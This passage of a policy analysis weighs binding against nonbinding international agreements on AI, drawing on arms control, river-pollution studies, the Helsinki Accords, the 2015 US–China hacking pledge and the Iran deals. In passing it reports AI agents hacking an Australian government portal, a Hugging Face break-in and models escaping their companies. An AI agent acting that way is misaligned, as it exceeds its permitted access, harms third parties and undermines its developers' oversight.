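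The heads of the leading companies, who would seem to gain most from speed, have also complicated the argument. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios reported. Calling for a slowdown doesn't commit them to one, and their companies have gone on competing. But if American companies did slow down on their own, the American lead would shrink and China would have given up nothing in return. An agreement under which China slowed down too could then protect the lead.

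### Whether an agreement would be premature

In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis accepts that AI can make weapons more dangerous but calls demands for an international agreement "premature". He was responding to calls for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Those calls grew after American researchers used AI to design new viruses, which attack only bacteria, in September 2025.

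Lewis thinks countries need a shared fear to reach an agreement. The Cuban missile crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders who remembered the Second World War, and a generation of arms agreements followed. He saw no similar fear of AI. China had expressed concern about AI weapons but seemed to believe it could manage the risk without pausing, and Russia's thinking was unclear.

Lewis considered two forms of agreement, one of which was a promise by the American, Chinese and Russian presidents not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons. He thought this unlikely because China and Russia were preoccupied and the Trump administration preferred to talk about trade.

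The other form would set performance thresholds, as the Missile Technology Control Regime does for exports of missile technology. Its strictest controls apply to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Lewis argues that nobody understands AI well enough to choose numbers that would last. The wide variation among thresholds in proposed AI treaties supports his argument. A threshold can also favour whoever proposes it. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China took care to suggest thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

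If governments cannot write a sensible threshold, making it nonbinding does not solve the problem. The missile regime is nonbinding, and its members still had to agree on a range and a payload. Lewis's objection therefore applies to both kinds of limits on AI, though more strongly to binding ones, which would be harder to correct. He adds that compliance would be hard to check, because equipment and research often have innocent uses. People trying to control biological weapons in earlier decades even considered restricting breweries.

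These are weak arguments against an incident channel. Officials need some idea of what to report, but they can use the channel without an exact measure of danger.

Lewis would rather amend existing treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, than write new ones for AI, but amending them would hardly be easier. The convention already bans developing biological weapons by any method, including AI. Its main weakness is that it has no system for checking compliance, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added one. An amendment would also be a new binding agreement, so a president would probably need another two-thirds vote in the Senate.

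The best reply to Lewis is that governments can use talks to work out the definitions they lack. The Washington Examiner reported that, before the first US–China session, the industry analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to seek basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model". Governments that agreed on such a definition, or on a common test, could better judge whether a limit made sense. They can also start with a crude rule and improve it, as the Basel committee did with bank capital.

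Lewis's claim that governments do not share a fear of AI became less convincing in 2026. The Trump administration had shown little interest in continuing Biden's AI talks with China, but by May officials were discussing an emergency channel. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes the change to alarm in both capitals over Mythos. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, calls the long gap in official talks remarkable given the growing number of incidents. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety on 19 November. A speech commits Xi to little, and no AI incident has frightened the two governments as the missile crisis did. Still, it has become harder to say that China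 will not discuss the subject.

The risks have also become more specific. After the Hugging Face break-in, officials could require companies to cut an AI agent off from the internet before testing how well it can hack. They could do so without a theory of superintelligence or a limit on computing.

Rapid progress, however, has strengthened Lewis's point about thresholds. If negotiators spend a year agreeing on which models count as dangerous, most new models may qualify by the time they finish. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel has studied the Hugging Face incident and warns of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. That warning is a reason to act, but it does not specify where to set a limit.

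### The Trump administration's objection

McBride, Thierer and Lewis could all change their minds if the lead mattered less or the science improved, but the Trump administration objects to international regulation of AI on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

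Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, gave the fullest account of the reasons. He said the governance of AI "must be local" because countries have different needs. He argued that international bodies would bring bureaucracy, and that governments could use central control over AI for tyranny in the name of safety. He also argued that rules aimed at speculative risks would protect big companies from competitors and shut poorer countries out of the AI economy. Finally, he warned against repeating the history of nuclear power, which he thinks the world largely abandoned out of fear.

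Kratsios told other governments that putting their own people first does not mean joining efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". This is the administration's strongest argument because it seems to cover every legal form. On this view, a nonbinding text achieves nothing and a binding one gives away power that a country should keep.

Other officials have taken the same position. In June 2026 Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau attacked the "myth of AI global governance", as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. He named the United Nations and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body that China promotes. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change,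 which he said had proved false.

Trump returned to the subject at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, but reports differ on one important word. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) and IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) both quote him as saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation", which IANS takes from White House press pool reports. Hürriyet Daily News has "globalist regulation" instead.

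If Trump said "robust", he was opposing strong rules both at home and abroad, which left room for weak international ones. If he said "globalist", he was opposing even weak international rules and said less about American law. "Globalist" fits better with his September speech and with Kratsios's statement at the New Delhi summit that some regulation was necessary to earn the public's trust, but this does not prove that Trump said it. In both versions, Trump went on to oppose anything that would "control and stifle" the technology and said that its "bad elements" needed careful management.

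The administration does not object to every international text. It accepted the incident channel with China, and it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at the same summit where Kratsios rejected global governance. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls that endorsement noteworthy because the United States had refused to endorse the Paris statement a year earlier. The administration also writes its own declarations. More than 20 countries support its Declaration on AI Opportunity, which favours light regulation, and in November India joined its San Francisco Declaration on supply chains, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

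In practice, the administration opposes international limits on AI, binding or not, and international bodies with authority over AI. It will sign nonbinding agreements to promote trade, exchange information or help manage a crisis.

The incident channel is also the best answer to Kratsios's dilemma. It is more than symbolic if officials use it, and neither country has given it the power to decide anything. A firmer agreement between the United States and China could also do without a large international bureaucracy. Any binding agreement limits a government's freedom to some extent, but governments accept that when they get something they want more.

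Local governance cannot deal with harm that crosses borders. When OpenAI's agents hacked the Australian portal, Australia could investigate, but it had no say in how an American company tested its models. The Trump administration also regulates across borders, so it seems to object to international rules mainly when other governments help to write them. Its November chip restrictions, for example, would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licences for advanced chips.

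Nuclear power is a poor example for Kratsios as well. American reactor exports depend on agreements with the buyers' governments. Public fear of nuclear power also grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so an agreement that prevented a serious AI accident might protect the industry he wants to promote.

Trump's comparison with climate change became less persuasive in September, when the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown. They know what their models can do, and they are not the people who warned about global warming. The administration can answer that large companies have reason to favor regulation, since they can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller rivals. That is a fair reason to examine the details of any rule they propose, but not to dismiss the break-ins.

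The White House has become more isolated. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes it and its allies as "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without governments setting ground rules. The administration could still strengthen the incident channel without changing its position, since doing so would not restrict what companies may build. The United States and China could name the officials who answer calls, list the incidents that require a warning, and set a deadline for giving it, say 24 hours.

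## Whether legal form changes compliance

A 24-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents could go into a binding or a nonbinding agreement. Supporters of treaties expect governments to meet the deadline more often if it is binding. Guzman (2003) assumes the same in *The Design of International Agreements* without testing it. Later research gives this view some support, but very little of that research concerns rivals who have promised each other to hold back a dangerous technology.

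### Why governments keep their promises

Sometimes a government keeps a promise because it would have done the same thing anyway. Guzman and Meyer list three consequences that may deter a government from breaking a promise it would rather not keep. The other side may stop keeping its own promises, it may retaliate, and other governments may become less willing to deal with the country that broke its promise. None of these consequences requires a court, so breaking a nonbinding agreement can lead to all three. Bradley and colleagues conclude that nonbinding agreements often work much as binding ones do.

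On this theory, legal form matters mainly because breaking a legal promise does more damage to a government's reputation. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that a legal duty leaves a government less room to reinterpret its promise in its own favour, and does it more harm if it backs out. Köppel and Sprinz (2019), in *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?*, add some domestic reasons. Many countries need their legislature's approval for a binding agreement, and then write it into laws that their courts enforce. A factory's owners may stop polluting a river because they fear a fine at home, whatever they think of international law.

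Guzman offers an explanation for why governments so often leave legal force out of their agreements, even if it would make their promises more believable. When a government breaks a treaty, it loses some of its reputation and nobody gains what it lost, whereas the damages a company pays for breaking a contract go to the other company. Governments that expect an occasional breach may therefore prefer agreements that do less harm to their reputation when broken.

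### A worked example

Suppose that a government could gain 10 by cheating once on an AI agreement. If the other side finds out, it ends cooperation that was worth 3 a year to the cheat. Governments care less about later years than about this one, so suppose that each year counts for 0.7 times the year before. The lost cooperation is then worth:

3 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.7² + 3 × 0.7³ + … = 3 × 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 7

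Suppose also that a detected breach costs 1 in reputation if the agreement is nonbinding and 4 if it is binding.

| | Nonbinding | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | 10 | 10 |
| Cost if the other side is certain to find out | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| Average cost if it has a one-in-two chance of finding out | 4 | 5.5 |

When detection is certain, the government cheats on the nonbinding agreement, because 8 is less than 10, and keeps the binding one, because 11 is more than 10. When the chance of detection is one half, it cheats on both, and it would keep the binding agreement only if that chance were above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

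If cheating is certain to be detected, legal form changes the decision only when the gain from cheating is between 8 and 11, a fairly narrow range. Below 8 the government would keep either agreement, and above 11 it would break either. Other changes can have the same effect as legal force. If cooperation were worth 4 a year instead of 3, the loss from ending it would be about 9.3, and the government would keep even the nonbinding agreement. If the government cared less about the future, so that each year counted for only 0.6 of the one before, it would break both agreements, because it would then lose only 8.5 by breaking the binding one.

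The example also shows that making an agreement binding can add to a government's losses without improving compliance. When the chance of detection is one half, the government breaks a binding agreement just as readily as a nonbinding one, but loses an average of 2 in reputation instead of 0.5.

All these numbers are invented. Nobody has measured how much reputation a government loses by breaking a treaty, or how much less it loses by breaking a nonbinding agreement. The loss may also be limited mostly to the subject of the broken agreement. In a survey experiment on how Americans and South Koreans see each other's compliance record, a breach in one area of international law did less damage to expectations of compliance in less closely related areas. If governments think the same way, breaking an AI agreement would mainly make it harder for a country to get another AI agreement.

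### Three things that people confuse

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates an agreement's legal form from how much it demands and from how it provides for monitoring and penalties. Governments can combine these in any way they like:

| Agreement | Binding | Demands | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Yes | Destroy a whole class of missiles | Inspectors on site |
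| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Yes | Little that either side had not planned | None of its own |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | No | Exact limits on enriching uranium | Inspectors on site |
| Lima statement, 2024 | No | No change in American policy | None |

Comparing the missile treaty with the Lima statement cannot show what legal force added, because the treaty also had inspectors and required far more. Binding agreements are not always stricter, since the nonbinding Iran deal was stricter than the binding Moscow Treaty.

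High compliance also doesn't necessarily mean that an agreement changed what governments do. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments comply with most of their treaties partly because most treaties require little. For example, a government that promised to "consider" limits on AI training could comply fully without limiting anything.

It is also hard to compare how often governments keep binding and nonbinding agreements because they choose the form themselves. Suppose they make ten easy promises and ten hard ones. They would keep nine of the easy ones in either form, but they would keep three of the hard ones if those were nonbinding and five if they were binding.

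- If governments make only the hard promises binding, they keep five of ten binding promises and nine of ten nonbinding ones. Legal force looks harmful, although it saved two promises.
- If they make only the easy promises binding, they keep nine of ten binding promises and three of ten nonbinding ones. Legal force looks enormously helpful, although it changed nothing.

Governments probably both ask for treaties when they fear cheating and sign treaties that commit them to what they already planned to do. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which had accepted a binding International Monetary Fund duty not to restrict certain foreign payments mostly complied with it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the difference in behavior between these countries and others came from the kind of country that accepted the duty.

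### Rivers, treaties and summit promises

Köppel and Sprinz made one of the few direct comparisons of binding and nonbinding agreements. They studied rivers that flow from one European country into another, where the upstream country has little reason to pay for cleaning water that its neighbour will use. Their data cover 39 rivers, 15 binding agreements and 9 nonbinding ones. They measured pollution by the oxygen that microbes consume in five days while breaking down sewage and other organic waste. They then compared how pollution changed between 1990 and 2007 in rivers with an agreement and rivers without one, allowing for differences in wealth, trade, democracy and population.

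Köppel and Sprinz found that binding agreements were associated with river pollution about a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been, while nonbinding agreements made no detectable difference. The gap persisted when they excluded rivers that had no agreement.

They also divided the agreements by whether they had precise terms and provisions for monitoring and settling disputes. Converted into percentages, their estimates are:

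| Type of agreement | Estimated reduction in pollution |
|---|---|
| Binding, with precise terms and strong monitoring | 30% |
| Binding, with vague terms and weak monitoring | 17% |
| Nonbinding, with precise terms and strong monitoring | 12% |
| Nonbinding, with vague terms and weak monitoring | 4% |

These results support both sides of the argument about AI, because legal force and good design each seem to help, and the best agreements had both. But the estimates for vague treaties and precise nonbinding agreements are too close, given their margins of error, to show which works better. Those may be the only realistic options when a strict treaty cannot win two-thirds of the Senate.

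The evidence is also fragile. It rests on 24 agreements, and much of it comes from the Danube basin. When Köppel and Sprinz removed the Danube, binding agreements as a whole still did better, but they could no longer detect an effect for any of the four types. When they accounted for new sewage treatment plants, they lost nearly half their data, and the best-designed binding agreements appeared to worsen water quality. Perhaps the countries that signed treaties had already decided to clean up their rivers. Cheating is also easy to detect on a river, because the country downstream can test the water.

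Earlier research conflicts with Köppel and Sprinz's findings. They cite several case studies in which nonbinding agreements did at least as well as treaties. They also cite a 2011 study by Helmut Breitmeier, Arild Underdal and Oran Young, which found that legal force raised compliance only slightly at best and that nonbinding agreements did better at solving the problem. The results may differ partly because most earlier researchers studied what governments did, while Köppel and Sprinz studied water quality.

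The largest review of treaties, published in 2022, found that those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not. Steven Hoffman, who led the review, said in Democracy Without Borders that the team spent ten years searching 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. Only 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, and they covered 53 treaties, his co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus.

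*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Global Strategy Lab's summary of its own research, reports that enforcement, through penalties such as fines or expulsion, was the only treaty feature studied that showed any promise. Treaties with procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency did no better than those without. The treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing what governments regarded as normal behaviour rather than through slower legal processes.

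Hoffman's team compared treaties with the absence of a treaty, not with nonbinding agreements, so the review cannot show that a nonbinding agreement would have done better. It also does not prove that oversight is useless for AI, because 53 treaties are a small and unusual sample, and arms control is hard to study with these statistical methods. The review does undermine the idea that a promise will work because it is law, and a binding AI treaty without penalties would resemble the treaties that mostly failed.

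Nonbinding promises also have a mixed record. In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) searched nearly 700 environmental agreements for ambitious, precise goals that carried no legal duty, such as the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. They found such goals in 80 treaties, which they grouped into eight subject areas. The goals could have changed policy in only two of these areas, acid rain in Europe and damage to the ozone layer. Even there, the goals mostly encouraged governments that already wanted to act and had little apparent effect on reluctant ones. The researchers chose goals that nobody could reach quickly, so their findings apply more to a pledge to "make AI safe" than to a promise to report an incident within 24 hours.

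In 2010, governments adopted the World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting foreign doctors and nurses, which was meant to discourage rich countries from draining poor ones of health workers. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports on interviews in four rich countries four years later. Most of the people interviewed knew of no significant policy change that had resulted from the code. Interviews eleven months after its adoption had produced almost the same answer.

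Promises made at G7 summits, the annual meetings of seven rich democracies, seem to be kept more often, though the scores depend heavily on who does the scoring. The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels put compliance with economic promises from 1975 to 1989 at roughly 30 percent. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which scores a selection of promises every year, usually finds about 75 percent. Its method is generous, since a country that only partly kept every promise would score 50 percent. G7 leaders also promise many things that their governments already plan to do. Neither score can be compared with one for similar binding promises, so neither shows how much difference legal force would have made.

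### Experiments on public opinion

Experiments on the public avoid the problem that governments choose the legal form of their agreements. Researchers give randomly assigned groups different versions of the same story and see whether people object more when a government has broken the law. If voters punish lawbreaking, a democratic government should have more to lose from breaking a binding agreement than a nonbinding one.

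Results so far suggest that legal status alone has a limited effect. In an experiment on torture, international law reduced public support for the practice, but it made little difference how binding the rules were. Precision and third-party enforcement mattered more. Raustiala also separates enforcement from legal form.

Chaudoin (2012) tested whether Americans would mind if their leader broke a trade agreement. Only people without an opinion on trade cared much about the breach, while those who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little. A president who broke an AI agreement might therefore lose some support among people who had not thought about AI, but little among those who already wanted faster development.

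In experiments about military aggression and human rights abuses, Americans also became less willing to punish a foreign government after it denied the charge. A statement from an international organisation cancelled out this effect, but such statements were less effective when the government admitted the act and argued that the law did not apply. A treaty may have one real advantage here, because a government that breaks a nonbinding agreement can always argue that no law applied.

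Surveys measure what people say about a hypothetical case, and Chinese leaders do not face voters. For an agreement between the United States and China, the reactions of officials and legislators would matter more than the public's, but researchers have studied them much less.

### The Helsinki Accords

The Helsinki Accords are the best-known case of a nonbinding agreement that mattered. The Soviet Union had wanted a European security conference for years, mainly to get the West to accept the borders that Soviet armies had drawn in 1945. In return, Western European governments wanted promises on human rights and freer movement of people and information. After almost two years of negotiation in Geneva, the leaders of 35 countries signed the text in Helsinki on 1 August 1975.

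The states that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 deliberately made it nonbinding. Unlike a treaty, it is not eligible for registration with the United Nations, according to its text, and President Gerald Ford told Americans before he left for Helsinki that it was not legally binding on anyone. This helped Ford with critics who accused him of signing away Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, whose annexation by the Soviet Union the United States had never recognised. The Soviet Union got the wording it wanted on borders, but not a peace treaty.

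The Soviet government published the Helsinki Accords in full in its newspapers, apparently confident that the clauses on human rights would change nothing. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few others set up a group in Moscow to collect evidence that the government was breaking them. Similar groups followed in Ukraine, Lithuania and elsewhere. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents published Charter 77 to demand that their government keep the commitments it had signed.

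At first the promises on human rights failed. The police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. By September 1982 almost all members of the Moscow group were in prison, in exile or abroad, and the group disbanded.

Legal force would probably not have saved them, because the Soviet Union was already under a legal duty. In 1973 it had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding UN treaty with many of the same promises as the accords. The treaty took effect in March 1976, and the Soviet government broke it and the accords with the same arrests. Charter 77 cited both texts. This is close to a controlled comparison, since one government made similar promises in both forms, and the legal form made no visible difference to what the police did.

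The Helsinki Accords set up follow-up meetings at which each government had to answer for its record. Western diplomats raised the cases of imprisoned dissidents by name at Belgrade in 1977 and 1978 and at Madrid from 1980 to 1983. The Soviet Union wanted the meetings to continue because it wanted trade and disarmament talks. By the time a third meeting ended in Vienna in January 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev's government had released most of its political prisoners and agreed to much stronger commitments on travel and religion.

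Scholars disagree about how much the accords contributed to the fall of communism. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that they helped by giving dissidents and Western governments a shared standard. Others put more weight on the failing Soviet economy and on Gorbachev. Even on Thomas's account, the effect took more than a decade, which would be a long delay for an agreement meant to get AI companies to report accidents.

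The military half of the accords is a better precedent for AI. Governments promised to give 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion. They mostly complied, though the United States accused the Soviet Union of giving too little information about a large exercise in 1981. In 1986 the same countries agreed in Stockholm on stricter rules, also nonbinding. These required 42 days' notice of exercises with 13,000 troops or more and let any country send inspectors, whom the host could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in the summer of 1987.

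The nonbinding Stockholm agreement got inspectors into the Soviet Union, which had resisted them for decades. It helped that giving notice of an exercise took little effort, that satellites could detect an undeclared one, and that Gorbachev wanted better relations. A binding treaty on the same subject proved no more durable. Russia stopped carrying out the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007, but went on admitting some inspectors under the successor to the Stockholm agreement for more than ten years afterward.

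### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

For years before 2015, American companies accused Chinese hackers of stealing designs, prices and negotiating plans to benefit Chinese competitors. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Barack Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from their thefts. By late August his officials were signaling that they might sanction Chinese companies before Xi Jinping's state visit. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington in September, and negotiators worked out a deal in a few days.

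On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal business secrets for the benefit of its own companies. They also agreed to answer requests for help with cybercrime, hold regular talks between ministers, and set up a hotline. The promise did not cover spying for national security. Neither side treated it as legally binding, and it did not provide for inspections.

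Three weeks later, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government were still attacking American technology and drug companies, with the first new attack coming the day after the announcement. The most careful count came from another security company, FireEye, in June 2016. FireEye tracked 72 groups it believed were based in China and found that their successful break-ins had fallen by about 90 percent in two years.

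The decline had begun in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the nonbinding promise, so compliance cannot explain all of it. FireEye suggested several causes, including the American charges, publicity about the hackers, and Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, which brought freelance hacking by officers under control. The promise may have sped up the decline or made it last, and it may also have let Xi take credit for something he was doing for his own reasons.

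The American government later concluded that China had gone back to stealing. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the bounds of the deal. The following month, the Justice Department charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that run computer systems for other businesses, which gave the hackers a way into those businesses too. China denied the accusation.

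Three readings of this record are still defensible:

- China complied for a year or two, then stopped when relations with the United States broke down over trade.
- China never really complied. It moved the work from the military to more skilful hackers at the Ministry of State Security, whom American companies caught less often.
- China kept to the letter of the promise, by its own lights. A stolen aircraft design can help both an air force and a manufacturer, and the promise covered only theft that was meant to help companies.

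The first explanation seems the most likely, since American officials themselves saw an improvement after 2015, but some shift to stealthier hacking probably accounts for part of what they saw. Outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing why the hackers took the files and who received them.

A treaty with the same wording would have had the same weakness. It would have let the United States call the thefts a breach of international law and take countermeasures, but the United States already had plenty of lawful ways to respond, and used criminal charges, sanctions and tariffs. Banning attacks on listed targets, whatever the intent, and agreeing on how to identify the attacker might have mattered more. Governments could have added both to the text without making the promise binding.

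### What would settle the question for AI

The ideal experiment would assign legal form to AI agreements at random. No government will agree to that, but bureaucratic rules sometimes have a similar effect. They probably explain why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2013 agreement with Vietnam was binding and its near-identical one with Australia was not. The form did not depend on how hard the promises were to keep. Researchers could collect such pairs and count how often each partner sent its safety information late or not at all. Vietnam and Australia differ in many other ways, so one pair would prove little, but 50 might show whether regulators send information on time more often when an agreement is binding. The findings would apply fairly well to the exchange of AI test results.

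It would apply less well to promises that a government has an interest in breaking. For those, the US–China incident channel could provide evidence if the two governments set a deadline for sending warnings. Outsiders already learn of many AI incidents from victims, security researchers and leaks. If each government published the number and dates of the warnings it had sent, researchers could compare them with the incidents known from other sources. A record of prompt warnings about models that had escaped from companies in the government's own country would be strong evidence that a nonbinding promise is enough. If the warnings covered only thefts by criminals, when neither government had anything to hide, they would show little about whether governments comply when they are tempted not to.

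A limit on training is riskier to test this way, because the first serious breach might be the one that matters. Governments would have to estimate the quantities in the worked example, beginning with the chance of catching a secret training run. If that chance is low, legal form hardly matters, and the Senate would be fighting over a treaty that either side could break undetected. If it is high, governments would also need to estimate how much a cheat could gain before the other side responded. The added penalty for breaking the law might outweigh a lead of a few weeks but not a permanent one.

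A trial could produce a first estimate of how well each government can detect the other's data centres, without limiting either side. The two governments could declare their largest data centres under a nonbinding agreement, then check each other's lists against what their own intelligence agencies had found. Each would learn of any data centres its agencies had found that the other left out, and how many of the declared ones its agencies had missed.

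## Whether commitments survive a change of president

Checking each other's data centres would help only if both governments kept doing it for years, and a new president might stop. Every president who has taken office since 1993 has replaced one from the other party. The two best-known American commitments of 2015 were the Iran nuclear deal and the emissions target under the Paris Agreement, and the United States abandoned both the next time the presidency changed parties. But it has also left treaties that the Senate approved almost unanimously, and has kept some nonbinding promises for decades.

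### The Iran nuclear deal of 2015

On 14 July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. In return, the other governments would lift sanctions.

The Obama administration made the Iran nuclear deal nonbinding mainly because Congress was hostile. The State Department told a member of Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and that nobody had signed it. The nonbinding form also let the United States restore its own sanctions without first proving that Iran had broken the law.

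In March 2015, while the Iran nuclear deal was still being negotiated, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that a new administration inherits its predecessor's obligations and that revoking the deal would violate international law. Iran later pointed to a UN Security Council resolution that had endorsed the deal. American lawyers answered that the resolution only "calls upon" countries to support the deal, which is usually the wording of a request.

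The text of the nuclear deal supports the American view, since it calls the promised steps "voluntary measures". When Iran sued the United States in 2018, it relied on a 1955 friendship treaty instead of the nuclear deal, which gave the International Court of Justice no jurisdiction. The court ordered the United States to let through food, medicine and parts for aircraft safety. The United States responded by ending the friendship treaty.

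Congress considered the deal in September 2015, under the review law it had passed that May. The House voted 269 to 162 against it, with 25 Democrats joining the Republicans. Most senators also opposed it, but not enough to overcome a filibuster.

Congress would not repeal the sanctions, so Obama used powers that the sanctions laws already gave him. The laws penalised foreign banks and companies that did business with Iran, but let the president waive many of the penalties for 120 or 180 days at a time. In January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the steps it had agreed to, waivers took effect and Obama revoked several of his own executive orders. The laws themselves did not change, so a later president could end the relief by letting the waivers lapse.

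Iran's side of the deal was harder to reverse. It had shipped out 98 percent of its enriched uranium and poured concrete into the core of a reactor, according to Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026).

Donald Trump renewed the sanctions waivers several times, then left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. In response, Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by 2021. When the United States tried in 2020 to use the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, 13 of the other 14 members of the Security Council objected, mostly because it had already left. European governments restored the sanctions themselves in 2025.

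Joe Biden's officials negotiated to rejoin the deal, but the talks failed. One obstacle was that Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under the next president, and Biden could not give one. Just Security argues that Biden missed an opportunity to rejoin when he took office.

### The Islamabad memorandum of 2026

On 17 June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end a war between their countries. Under the 14-point text in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), the United States would lift its naval blockade within 30 days and immediately allow Iran to sell oil. Iran would arrange safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz, free of charge for 60 days. The governments would negotiate a final deal covering Iran's nuclear programme within the same 60 days, a deadline they could extend. Chatham House's *The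 US–Iran memorandum of understanding nods to international law* (2026) judged that the terms met nearly all of Iran's demands.

The June 2026 memorandum of understanding between the United States and Iran does not make clear whether it is binding. It uses "undertakes", "agree" and "Parties", which the State Department tells negotiators to avoid in nonbinding texts, but it omits the usual treaty clauses on amendment, exit and disputes. Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, called the text ambiguous in the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). He also noted that Vice President JD Vance had spoken of additional "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, some of them oral. The State Department apparently decided that the memorandum was nonbinding, since it later gave Congress the statement of legal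 authority it uses for such agreements.

The News International's *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress* (2026) reports that the White House sent Congress the text the day after the signing. That satisfied only part of the 2015 review law, which covers any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, binding or not. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* explains that the president must also send an assessment of whether the United States can verify the agreement and a certification that it serves US nonproliferation goals. Kittrie found no sign that the administration had sent either.

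During Congress's 30-day review of an agreement, the law also bars the president from easing sanctions that Congress imposed. The Treasury licensed Iranian oil sales four days after Congress received the text. Vance said a Justice Department memo allowed this. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once ran the office that wrote the memo, argued in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions* that the law forbade it. But he told Semafor that lawsuits would probably fail because few people had standing to sue. Just Security argued that Congress should repeal the review law because obeying it would delay the sanctions relief on which the peace depended.

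The arrangement collapsed within three weeks. On 7 July the Treasury revoked the oil licence and gave companies ten days to finish their business, according to WilmerHale's *New Iran Authorization Implements Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). The administration acted after Iran attacked three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, as CBS News' *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers* (2026) reported. American forces struck Iran again. The next day Trump said the memorandum "is over", according to The News International's *Trump says Memorandum of Understanding with Iran ‘is over’* (2026).

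The 60 days ran out in August without a final deal. By November Vance was negotiating indirectly for a new ceasefire (Aydogan's *Vice President Vance leads quiet push for new US-Iran deal* (2026)). Pakistan, the mediator, still called the memorandum the only route to a settlement. In early December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the memorandum was no longer on the agenda, though a new Iranian proposal borrowed from it (Dunya News' *Islamabad memorandum no longer on agenda, send new proposal* (2026)). He accused the United States of breaking the memorandum two weeks after Trump signed it, and said Iran's basic condition for any new agreement was a credible guarantee against another war.

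The memorandum failed because it depended on two enemies refraining from attacks, and neither government was willing to leave an attack unanswered. A change of president did not cause the failure, and a ratified treaty would have depended on the same restraint.

### The Paris Agreement

On 12 December 2015, the last day of the Paris climate talks, the final draft included a clause stating that developed countries "shall" lead by setting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. American negotiators rejected it because a binding target might have needed the Senate's consent. A UN official read out a change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later.

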